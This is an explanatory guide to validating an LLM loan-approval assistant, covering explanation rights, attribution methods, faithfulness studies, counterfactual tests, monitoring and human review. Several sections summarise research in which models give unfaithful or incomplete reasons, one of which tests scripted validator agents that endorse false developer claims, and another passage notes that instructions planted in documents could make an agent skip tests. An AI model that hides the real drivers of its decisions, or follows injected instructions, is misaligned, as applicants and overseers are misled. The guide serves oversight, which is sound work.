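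EU law has two rights to an explanation. The first covers decisions that software makes alone. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court said that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not.

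The second right, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, also covers decisions that a person bases on the output of a high-risk system, so having a loan officer make the decision does not exempt the bank. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

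### How a scorecard produces its reasons

A conventional scorecard gives points for each factor and approves applicants above a pass mark. The CFPB's commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal. One is to compare the applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
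|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| Card balances | 22 | 41 | 19 |
| Age of oldest account | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 52 |

The debt ratio and the card balances account for 47 of the 52 points, so they are the main reasons. A validator can check this with a calculator. Raising the points for both to the average would give the applicant only 197 points, so an applicant who fixes the problems named in accurate reasons may still be declined.

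### Why this does not carry over

The loan assistant has no points to compare, and its written reason may not name the factor that decided the recommendation. Having it write the reason first does not solve this, because everything else in the file can still influence the recommendation.

Validators of complex conventional models often use SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. SHAP starts from typical values, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over different orders. Suppose a model uses only income and debt ratio, and estimates a typical applicant's chance of default at 5%. Switching the debt ratio first raises the estimate from 5% to 8%. Switching income first also raises it to 8%, and switching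 the debt ratio next raises it to 9%. SHAP then gives the debt ratio the average of 3 points and 1 point, which is 2.

Both methods need only inputs and outputs, so a validator can technically run them on an LLM, but the cost is a problem. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP on three small open models that estimated the chance of repayment from 21 fields. Each application took about 440 calls, which would cost $22 at five cents a call. The loan assistant gives a word instead of a probability, so the validator might need to repeat each call 20 times, which would cost $440 per application.

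Free text also makes the results hard to use. The features are then tokens or words, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out. For an applicant's letter, the output would be hundreds of small scores for words like "my" and "May", which a lender can't put in a refusal notice. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) adds that such methods can be sensitive to small changes in the input.

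SHAP and similar methods are still useful for finding influences that should not be there. In *Accept or Deny?*, an attribution method suggested that the loan's ID number was the strongest influence on most decisions about US applications. These methods can also contradict a model's own account. When AlMarri and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B how the debt-to-income ratio affects repayment, its answer was "negative", but SHAP showed that high ratios raised its estimates.

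### Whether stated reasoning reflects what influenced the answer

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They usually test this by planting a hint. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

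Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low faithfulness is not inherent to reasoning models. The figures depend on how researchers classify a mention. In earlier work by Young, three classification methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases.

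A lender has more reason to worry about the gap between the reasoning and the final answer, because applicants see only the answer. Young's keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed one of the same 12 models, and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most faithful reasoning in Young's test.

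A planted hint is more like a line in an applicant's letter, such as "your branch manager told me this would be approved", than like an income or a debt. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), at the US bank BNY, tested ordinary facts of the latter kind in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They had eight set-ups of Claude, GPT and Gemini models choose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients. The models saw 18 facts about each client and named the three that had most influenced their choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to a very different value and ran each altered profile three times.

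For two Claude models, changing the fact named first changed the model's choice about 62% of the time, changing the second did so 44% of the time, and changing the third 32%. The named facts therefore mattered, roughly in the order stated. But across all eight set-ups, at least one unnamed fact had more effect than the weakest named one in about 58% of answers. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because each estimate comes from only three runs and the largest of 15 such estimates will be large partly by chance.

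Pawar and colleagues also kept one fact and blanked out the other 17, to see whether that fact alone was enough to produce the same choice. An unnamed fact again did better than the weakest named one in about 58% of answers. With GPT-5.4, more reasoning lowered the figure on this test from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting.

### Testing the loan assistant's reasons

These experiments all change the input and rerun the model, which a bank can do without seeing inside the LLM. Access to the model's internals may not add much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM three tools for reading another model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change that model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Making the edits and rerunning the model worked much better. For example, Gemma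 3 27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters, so the names had caused most of the errors.

For the loan assistant, the validator can run three tests:

- **Change the cited factor** to an acceptable value. The recommendation should usually change.
- **Change an uncited factor** that the policy treats as irrelevant. The recommendation should stay the same.
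- **Compare the reasons across reruns** of the same application. Reasons that contradict one another cannot all be right.

Suppose the assistant recommends declining an applicant and writes, "Debt payments are 46% of income, above the 40% limit." Her letter also says that she does seasonal work, which the policy does not count against anyone whose yearly income is high enough, as hers is. The validator suspects that it matters anyway, because the robustness tests found a problem with irregular income. The validator therefore tests both factors, separately and together, with 20 runs of each version:

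| | Letter mentions seasonal work | Mention removed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 46% | 19 declines | 19 declines |
| Debt ratio 34% | 17 declines | 1 decline |

Changing the debt ratio or the seasonal work alone makes little difference, because either one is enough for a decline. A validator who tested only those changes would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered. Their effect shows only when both are removed. The written reason is true but leaves out a second reason, which the policy does not allow. If the applicant pays off her debts and applies again, the assistant will probably recommend declining her again.

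Reruns alone would not have exposed this, because all 19 declines of the original application might cite only the debt ratio. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since most of the models it tested wrote very similar reasoning even when they reached opposite answers to the same question. The 17 declines at a ratio of 34% are more informative. If the assistant still says in some of them that the debts are too high, it is inventing reasons.

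When the validator changes the debt ratio, the new value has to match every bank statement and credit record in the file. The validator should replace values instead of deleting them, because a missing value should lead to "refer".

Testing this case took 80 runs and cost $4, but one case does not show how often the problem occurs. To estimate that, the validator can take 100 random declines, change every factor cited in the written reasons to an acceptable value, and rerun each case several times. If the assistant still declines 12 of the 100 cases in most reruns, its written reasons probably leave out something decisive in about 7% to 20% of all declines.

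Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured the same failure in 20 LLMs that explained refusals under fixed rules, such as those for US public housing. In one case, a family's assets were above the limit and it also owned a suitable home. Either was enough to disqualify it, but the explanation mentioned only the assets. When several rules applied, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason were incomplete, so a person who changed only what was named would still have been refused. The strongest commercial models named everything that had to change in 92% to 99% of refusals involving several rules, but averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

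Two of Arunkumar V's results are easy to apply. Asking for every rule behind the refusal improved all 14 open models that had room to improve. The wording of the question also matters when an LLM judge checks the reasons. When asked whether the reasons were correct, GPT-6 Luna could barely separate explanations that would help from those that would not (an AUC of 0.62), but its AUC rose to 0.97 when it was asked whether acting on them would work.

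The Irish branch could use the same reruns to tell applicants what would have changed the result, as the EU court suggested. But *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that people may read too much into such statements when the model is complex. An applicant told that paying off a debt would have changed the result may take a year to do so, and by then a change in her income or job could make the advice wrong. The validator should therefore check that the advice still works after small changes to the rest of the file.

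### Letting a conventional model decide

The bank could avoid much of this problem by using the LLM only to read the application and fill in fixed fields, such as monthly income, monthly debts and the start date of the current job. Ordinary software would then apply the policy rules, and a scorecard would assign points. The reasons for a decision would come from the rules the applicant failed and the points they missed, as they do for any conventional model. The validator could check each field against an answer key and test the scorecard with the usual methods.

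A conventional model might also make better decisions. On the loan records that AlMarri and colleagues used, one had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the best of the three small LLMs. Larger LLMs may do better, but the bank would have to show that they do.

The main drawback of a scorecard is that it leaves out any fact that has no field. An applicant might explain that she missed two payments while she was in hospital and has since caught up. An officer or an LLM could take that into account, but a scorecard will count two missed payments. Young makes a similar point about systems that translate a question into code before solving it. This makes their reasoning faithful by design, but it does not work for open-ended problems. The bank could send letters that describe unusual circumstances to an officer, though this would mean more manual work. Adding a field such as "income stability: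 low" would only bring back the LLM's unexplained judgement.

Extraction errors can also produce false reasons. If the LLM reads a monthly debt of $900 as $1,900, "debt-to-income ratio" will accurately explain the score, even though the applicant's actual ratio is lower. Showing applicants the extracted figures would let them correct such mistakes.

The LLM should not write the refusal letter freely either. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a case in which an LLM received the contribution of each factor to a credit score and had to explain the result. Four of the factors it named could be checked, and it reversed the direction of three of them. It never mentioned the loan amount, which had by far the largest effect. This is only one case, but using a fixed sentence for each reason would prevent the error. Having the LLM work out the factors itself is no better. *Could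 Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when the LLM was not given the real ranking of factors, its answers generally had low agreement with that ranking.

### Whether tested, consistent reasons are good enough

A bank could object that this holds an LLM to a higher standard than a loan officer. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often misreport why they made a choice, and lenders do not run experiments on their officers' explanations. When a person makes the decision, the CFPB's commentary requires only that the reasons relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person reviewed. The bank could therefore argue that an LLM's reasons should be acceptable if they hold up in tests and stay the same across reruns, especially since an officer makes the final decision.

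The argument is right that the assistant's reasons need not be perfect. If changing the cited factors reverses 97 of 100 declines, those reasons may well be more accurate than an officer's. But that depends on the test results, and consistency is little extra evidence, because the assistant in the worked case could give the same incomplete reason all 19 times. An unstated reason also does more harm in an LLM, because a prejudice against seasonal workers affects everyone who applies rather than only one officer's applicants.

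A bank also gets little protection from the commentary on human decisions if its officers copy the assistant's reason without opening the file, because they have not reviewed the factors in that reason. A bank that relies on this argument should have its officers record which facts they checked, and the validator should compare those records with the refusal letters.

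## Deciding on approval and repeating the review after changes

The validator has now measured error rates and found a gap between two sets of names, a weak segment and some incomplete reasons. Whether the bank can launch the loan assistant depends on limits it should have written down before the first test.

A limit on errors needs both a number and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the bank accepts wrong approvals for at most 5% of the applicants whom the assistant should decline. In the earlier test, the assistant wrongly approved 6 of 150 (4%), so the true rate could be from about 2% to 8.5%. The assistant passes if the limit applies to the estimate but fails if it applies to the top of the range. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the bank would need to test roughly 1,500 such applicants to bring the top of the range below 5%. The bank therefore has to choose the rule and the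 sample size together.

### From findings to a decision

The validator grades each finding by how much harm it does, how many people it affects and whether anyone would notice in time. The bank should define the grades in advance too. For the loan assistant, the findings might look like this:

| Test | Limit set beforehand | Result | Grade | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs with two sets of names | Net gap of 2 points | 3.2 points | Critical | Remove names before the LLM reads the file, then retest |
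| Paraphrases, irregular income | 5 points due to wording | 47.5 points | High | Send these applications to officers without a recommendation |
| Declines that persist after the cited problems are fixed | 5 of 100 | 12 of 100 | High | Officers write the reasons from the file |
| Planted errors that officers correct | At least 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 | High | Cap each officer's caseload, then repeat the trial |
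| Wrong approvals | 5%, applied to the estimate | 4% | Medium | Keep labelling live cases to narrow the range |

The validator refuses approval while any critical finding is open. If the worst open finding is graded high, the validator can approve with conditions, but only if a working control limits the harm in the meantime. If only medium or low findings are open, the validator can approve with a date for fixing them.

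Under this rule, the validator refuses to approve the loan assistant for now. The difference in recommendations between names is critical because an officer who sees one application cannot tell that another name would have changed the recommendation. The developers can try removing names from the applications, but the validator has to check that none remain in email addresses, signatures or scanned payslips. If the difference disappears, the validator can give the bank a conditional approval.

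Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a test. "Improve treatment of irregular income" is too vague to check. The condition should state the required behavior, such as "The software sends every application with irregular income to an officer", which the validator can test with letters that describe such income in unusual ways. The approval should also expire on a fixed date, or a temporary control may stay in place for years.

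A weak report on the same assistant might consist of one sentence: "The assistant was right in 89.4% of 500 cases, above the 85% threshold." Even if true, this sentence leaves out all the failures in the table. If the 85% threshold isn't in the dated test plan, readers can't tell whether someone chose it after seeing the result. Payzun and colleagues want reports to give results by category, the worst failures, the handling of uncertain cases and evidence that fixes worked.

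### What triggers a new review

An approval covers the versions and the use on the scope sheet, so a change to either reopens part of the review:

| Change | What the validator repeats |
|---|---|
| New LLM version | The whole test plan, because any behaviour may have changed |
| New prompt | Accepted cases, known failures, matched pairs, paraphrases and written reasons |
| New lending policy in the document store | The answer key, the search tests and every case near a changed limit |
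| New or altered tool | Exact checks of the tool, then traces of how the assistant uses it |
| New use, such as loans up to $50,000 | The scope sheet, the risk rating and tests on new cases |

For conventional models, the Federal Reserve likewise suggests that banks consider new analysis and a review of existing controls when they extend a model to a new use. Staff changes can matter as much as software changes. If the bank halves the number of officers, the results of the trial that measured how many errors they catch no longer apply.

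Testing a new version on cases that the old one has already handled is called regression testing. Suppose the bank has 400 accepted cases, meaning that experts have agreed on the right answers. The old LLM gets 380 right and the new one 384:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 366 | 14 |
| **Old version wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The total rises by four, but 14 applicants who used to get the right recommendation now get a wrong one. The evidence that the new version is better overall is also weak, since McNemar's test on the 18 gains and 14 losses gives a *p*-value of about 0.48.

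Some of the answers would have changed even without an update. With the within-case correlation of 0.8 used earlier, rerunning the old version would change about four answers from right to wrong and about four from wrong to right. The validator can identify these unstable cases by running both versions 20 times on each of the 14 cases, which costs $28 at five cents a run.

The next step is to read the failures. If 15 of the 18 errors the new version fixed were needless referrals, and 9 of its 14 new errors are wrong declines of seasonal workers, it is more accurate but does more harm. The bank should keep the old version until the developers fix the problem. If the vendor is about to retire the old version, the bank can switch to the new one and send seasonal workers' applications straight to officers.

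The accepted set must include cases that the old version got wrong. Otherwise the new version can only match the old score or fall below it. Payzun and colleagues also suggest testing a new version before the switch, first by running it in the background on live work and then by giving it a small share of real cases. Officers would not see its recommendations during the background stage, so its mistakes could not affect applicants.

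### Monitoring after launch

Validators of conventional models often watch for changes in the applicants with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a field into bands and compare each band's share in the original data, *e_i*, with its share now, *a_i*:

PSI = Σ (*a_i* − *e_i*) ln(*a_i*/*e_i*)

Suppose 50% of applicants originally had a debt ratio below 20%, 30% had one between 20% and 40%, and 20% had one above 40%. Now the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.15 × ln(50/35) + 0 + 0.15 × ln(35/20), or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift. This result falls between the two, so the change is worth investigating.

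The PSI still works for the loan assistant's numerical fields, and for the shares of "approve", "refer" and "decline". It does not work directly on letters, because text has no natural bands. The PSI for every numerical field would be zero if applicants started writing their letters with chatbots while their incomes and debts stayed the same, or if the vendor changed the LLM. Three substitutes cover different parts of this gap.

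**Clusters of inputs.** The validator assigns new letters to the clusters from the original test and calculates the PSI on the cluster shares. In the earlier example, applicants with irregular income were 3% of the total and had an error rate of 20%, against 2% for everyone else. If their share rises to 9%, the PSI is only about 0.07, which counts as stable under the rule of thumb, but the overall error rate rises from about 2.5% to 3.6%. Weak clusters therefore need their own alerts, and so do letters that fit no cluster. The bank must also keep the embedding model fixed, because a new one could move letters between clusters even if the applicants had not changed.

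**Fixed test cases.** Rerunning 50 cases costs $2.50 a night. Use of cases that the assistant has consistently got right means that a failure suggests the assistant has changed. If an update breaks 5% of such cases, the chance that at least one of the 50 will fail is 92%. If it breaks 1%, the chance is 39%.

Fixed test cases mostly detect failures that somebody has seen before. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an LLM system that checks daily for every known pattern of plausible-looking failure. Such failures had previously gone undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. The paper builds on an earlier study of 22 incidents, in which an audit blocked 87% of repeat failures but prevented none before they first occurred. People had found about 70% of those incidents by looking at the output as a user would.

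**Sampled human review.** Experts can find new kinds of failure by deciding a random sample of live applications without seeing the recommendations. The sample has to be large enough to show a change in the error rate. If the rate is 2.5%, a monthly sample of 100 will contain five or more errors about one month in nine, so five errors is weak evidence that the rate has doubled. Fifteen errors in 300 cases over three months would be much stronger evidence, because a 2.5% rate would produce that many only about 1% of the time.

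The bank must also decide in advance how to respond to an alert. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, warns that a bank with no fallback will be reluctant to switch off a malfunctioning system. Breeden recommends preset triggers and a simpler model that already handles a small share of the work. For the loan assistant, the fallback could be the old credit score and the officers, if the bank still has enough officers.

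Breeden wants monitoring to replace validation before launch as the main control, partly on the grounds that LLMs continuously learn from new data. This overstates the problem for a fixed, dated version of a model, which does not learn from the applications it processes. The conditions in which the bank uses it still change, so the bank needs both validation before launch and monitoring afterwards.

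### People who watch for rare errors

The usual safeguard is a person who checks each output. Breeden, whose company sells AI monitoring, calls relying on this "one of the great fallacies" and gives three psychological reasons. Attention declines during long, uneventful monitoring, for which Breeden cites a review by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. People also look less carefully for things they rarely find, as newly trained airport screeners did in one experiment. They also come to trust a machine that is usually right, such as a driver-assistance system.

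The abstract of See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, a study of nuclear weapons parts, reports that 82 inspectors rejected 85% of defective parts and 35% of good ones, which shows that careful inspection can both miss defects and reject good parts. Breeden cites the study as evidence that inspectors detect fewer defects when defects are rarer, but the abstract doesn't report that effect.

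Other experiments support Breeden's claim about rarity. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. But searching an image is very different from reading a loan file.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In the study, 36 people supervised an AI coding agent through six tasks, two of which contained a defect that the standard checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

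A third of the tasks had a hidden defect and another third had a visible one, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Participants did at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, so simple laziness was not the cause either. Many of the checks were too general to expose the defect, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. For the loan assistant, a log showing that an officer opened the file is therefore poor evidence that the officer checked the debt ratio.

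Seeing a failure helped only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A better display may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

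### Seeded errors, workload limits and practice

One reply to Breeden is to plant known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that the bank must count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. They combine the two rates into a measure of how well people tell good work from bad:

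*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. If officers correct 50% of planted errors and wrongly overrule 5% of sound recommendations, *d′* is 1.64. If they correct 70% but overrule 13% after a warning, *d′* is 1.65, which means they have become more suspicious without getting better at telling errors from sound recommendations.

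Chen and Howe found much the same when they tested seeded errors as a remedy. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours, which were present in 4% of the images. Either two people read each image, or one person did and also read extra images with known targets and feedback, which brought the overall share with a target to 44%. The extra images increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. They also describe earlier experiments with short bursts of frequent targets. Two of these, with professional cell examiners and baggage screeners, improved sensitivity, but the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen cases.

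Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile. If 30 of 1,000 recommendations each month are wrong declines, the warning in the example would spare six more applicants a wrong decline, but officers would also question about 78 more sound recommendations. That may be worthwhile if questioning a recommendation means a second look by a colleague, but not if it means overturning a correct decision. Tests with seeded errors also cover only the types of error that somebody thought to plant.

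Another reply is to limit the workload. US airport screeners work at the X-ray machine for at most 30 minutes at a time. It is unclear where that limit came from, according to Speed, Silva and colleagues in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*. A bank should base its own limit on a trial that compares how well officers detect errors at different caseloads.

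The choice of system also affects the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 applications, that is a difference of 96 reviews.

Officers also need practice at deciding without the assistant. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors' detection rate for one type of growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their hospitals introduced AI. Because the study was observational, lost skill may not explain the whole drop. US rules require nuclear reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an annual test. The bank could have every officer decide some applications unaided each month. This would also let the bank check whether the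 assistant still improves decisions.

Breeden's remedy is to have a second LLM compare each sampled output with specific statements written by people, and to send only doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Errors should then be more common among the cases the reviewer sees, which should help the reviewer stay attentive. People still need to check a sample of the cases the LLM did not flag.

LLM reviewers can miss errors and reject correct work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts of company figures, some with a planted error. It looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The software should therefore require a fixed set of checks instead of letting the LLM decide how many to do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports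 that on compliance tasks, long accounts of how the work was done led some LLM reviewers to reject correct work.

### AI agents as validators

Banks could also use AI agents in the validation itself, for example to draft findings and compare a model with its documentation. The agents' contribution is hard to measure because a bank that introduces an agent usually digitises its records and automates routine tests as well. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes two comparisons. The first compares manual practice with an automated workflow that has no LLM. The second compares that automated workflow with the same workflow plus an agent, and credits the agent only with faults that the automated tests did not report.

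The paper tests this scoring method rather than any real agent. Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an invented credit scorecard, with five planted faults in total, and wrote five fixed sets of responses:

| Scripted behaviour | All faults found | Faults beyond the automated tests | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the automated report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | – |
| Escalates everything | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
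| Flags harmless differences | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported as faults |
| Accepts the developers' statements | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false statements endorsed |
| Gives the prepared right answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | – |

The four flawed behaviours detected no faults beyond those found by ordinary automation. In one of the two remaining faults, the model predicted 20 defaults for a group of borrowers that had 45, and a developer's note described this as acceptable. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automatic check for this, the first behaviour's score rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, although its method had not changed. The experiment shows how easily a bank could overrate an agent, but not how much a real agent would add.

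An agent could also save time by explaining faults that the tests have already found. If the agent costs $100,000 plus $100 per validation, and staff time costs $150 an hour, it would have to save just over 67 hours per validation to break even if the bank does ten validations, or 14 hours if it does fifty.

Ahmadi Achachlouei argues that agents must never have the authority to waive tests or approve models. The developers' documents that an agent reads could contain an instruction to skip a test, whether by accident or on purpose. An agent that accepts the developers' claims would also approve models on the basis of any errors in those claims. A good record is only limited reassurance, because an agent with no failures in 12 independent cases could still have a failure rate of about 22%. The software should therefore block these actions, however well the agent has behaved. A named person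 should make the decision, because the bank needs somebody who can defend it and answer for it.

### When the reviewer's tools share the same LLM

Suppose the same LLM runs the loan assistant, writes the test letters, judges the written reasons and drafts the findings. One mistake can then affect all four steps, even though they look like separate checks. If the LLM wrongly treats seasonal work as a sign of risk, it may write test letters in which seasonal workers struggle with debt, accept "unstable income" as a good reason for declining them, and report no problem.

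Using different LLMs to review helps. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten scientific papers, partly by deleting important details. The LLMs caught largely different errors, so combining their reviews worked well. However, they may all miss some types of error, and the test did not measure false alarms.

A second vendor's LLM is no help if both models rely on the same wrong source. If both use the outdated 35% policy, both will recommend declining an applicant at 38%. Gan and Gan make the same point about a human reviewer and a model that share incorrect reference material.

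The validator can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 40 and their misses are unrelated, about 16 errors will get past both. If 35 get past both, the second checker catches only five errors that the first one missed, and the bank should spend the money on a different kind of check instead. For the debt limit, that could be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the ratio with the current policy.
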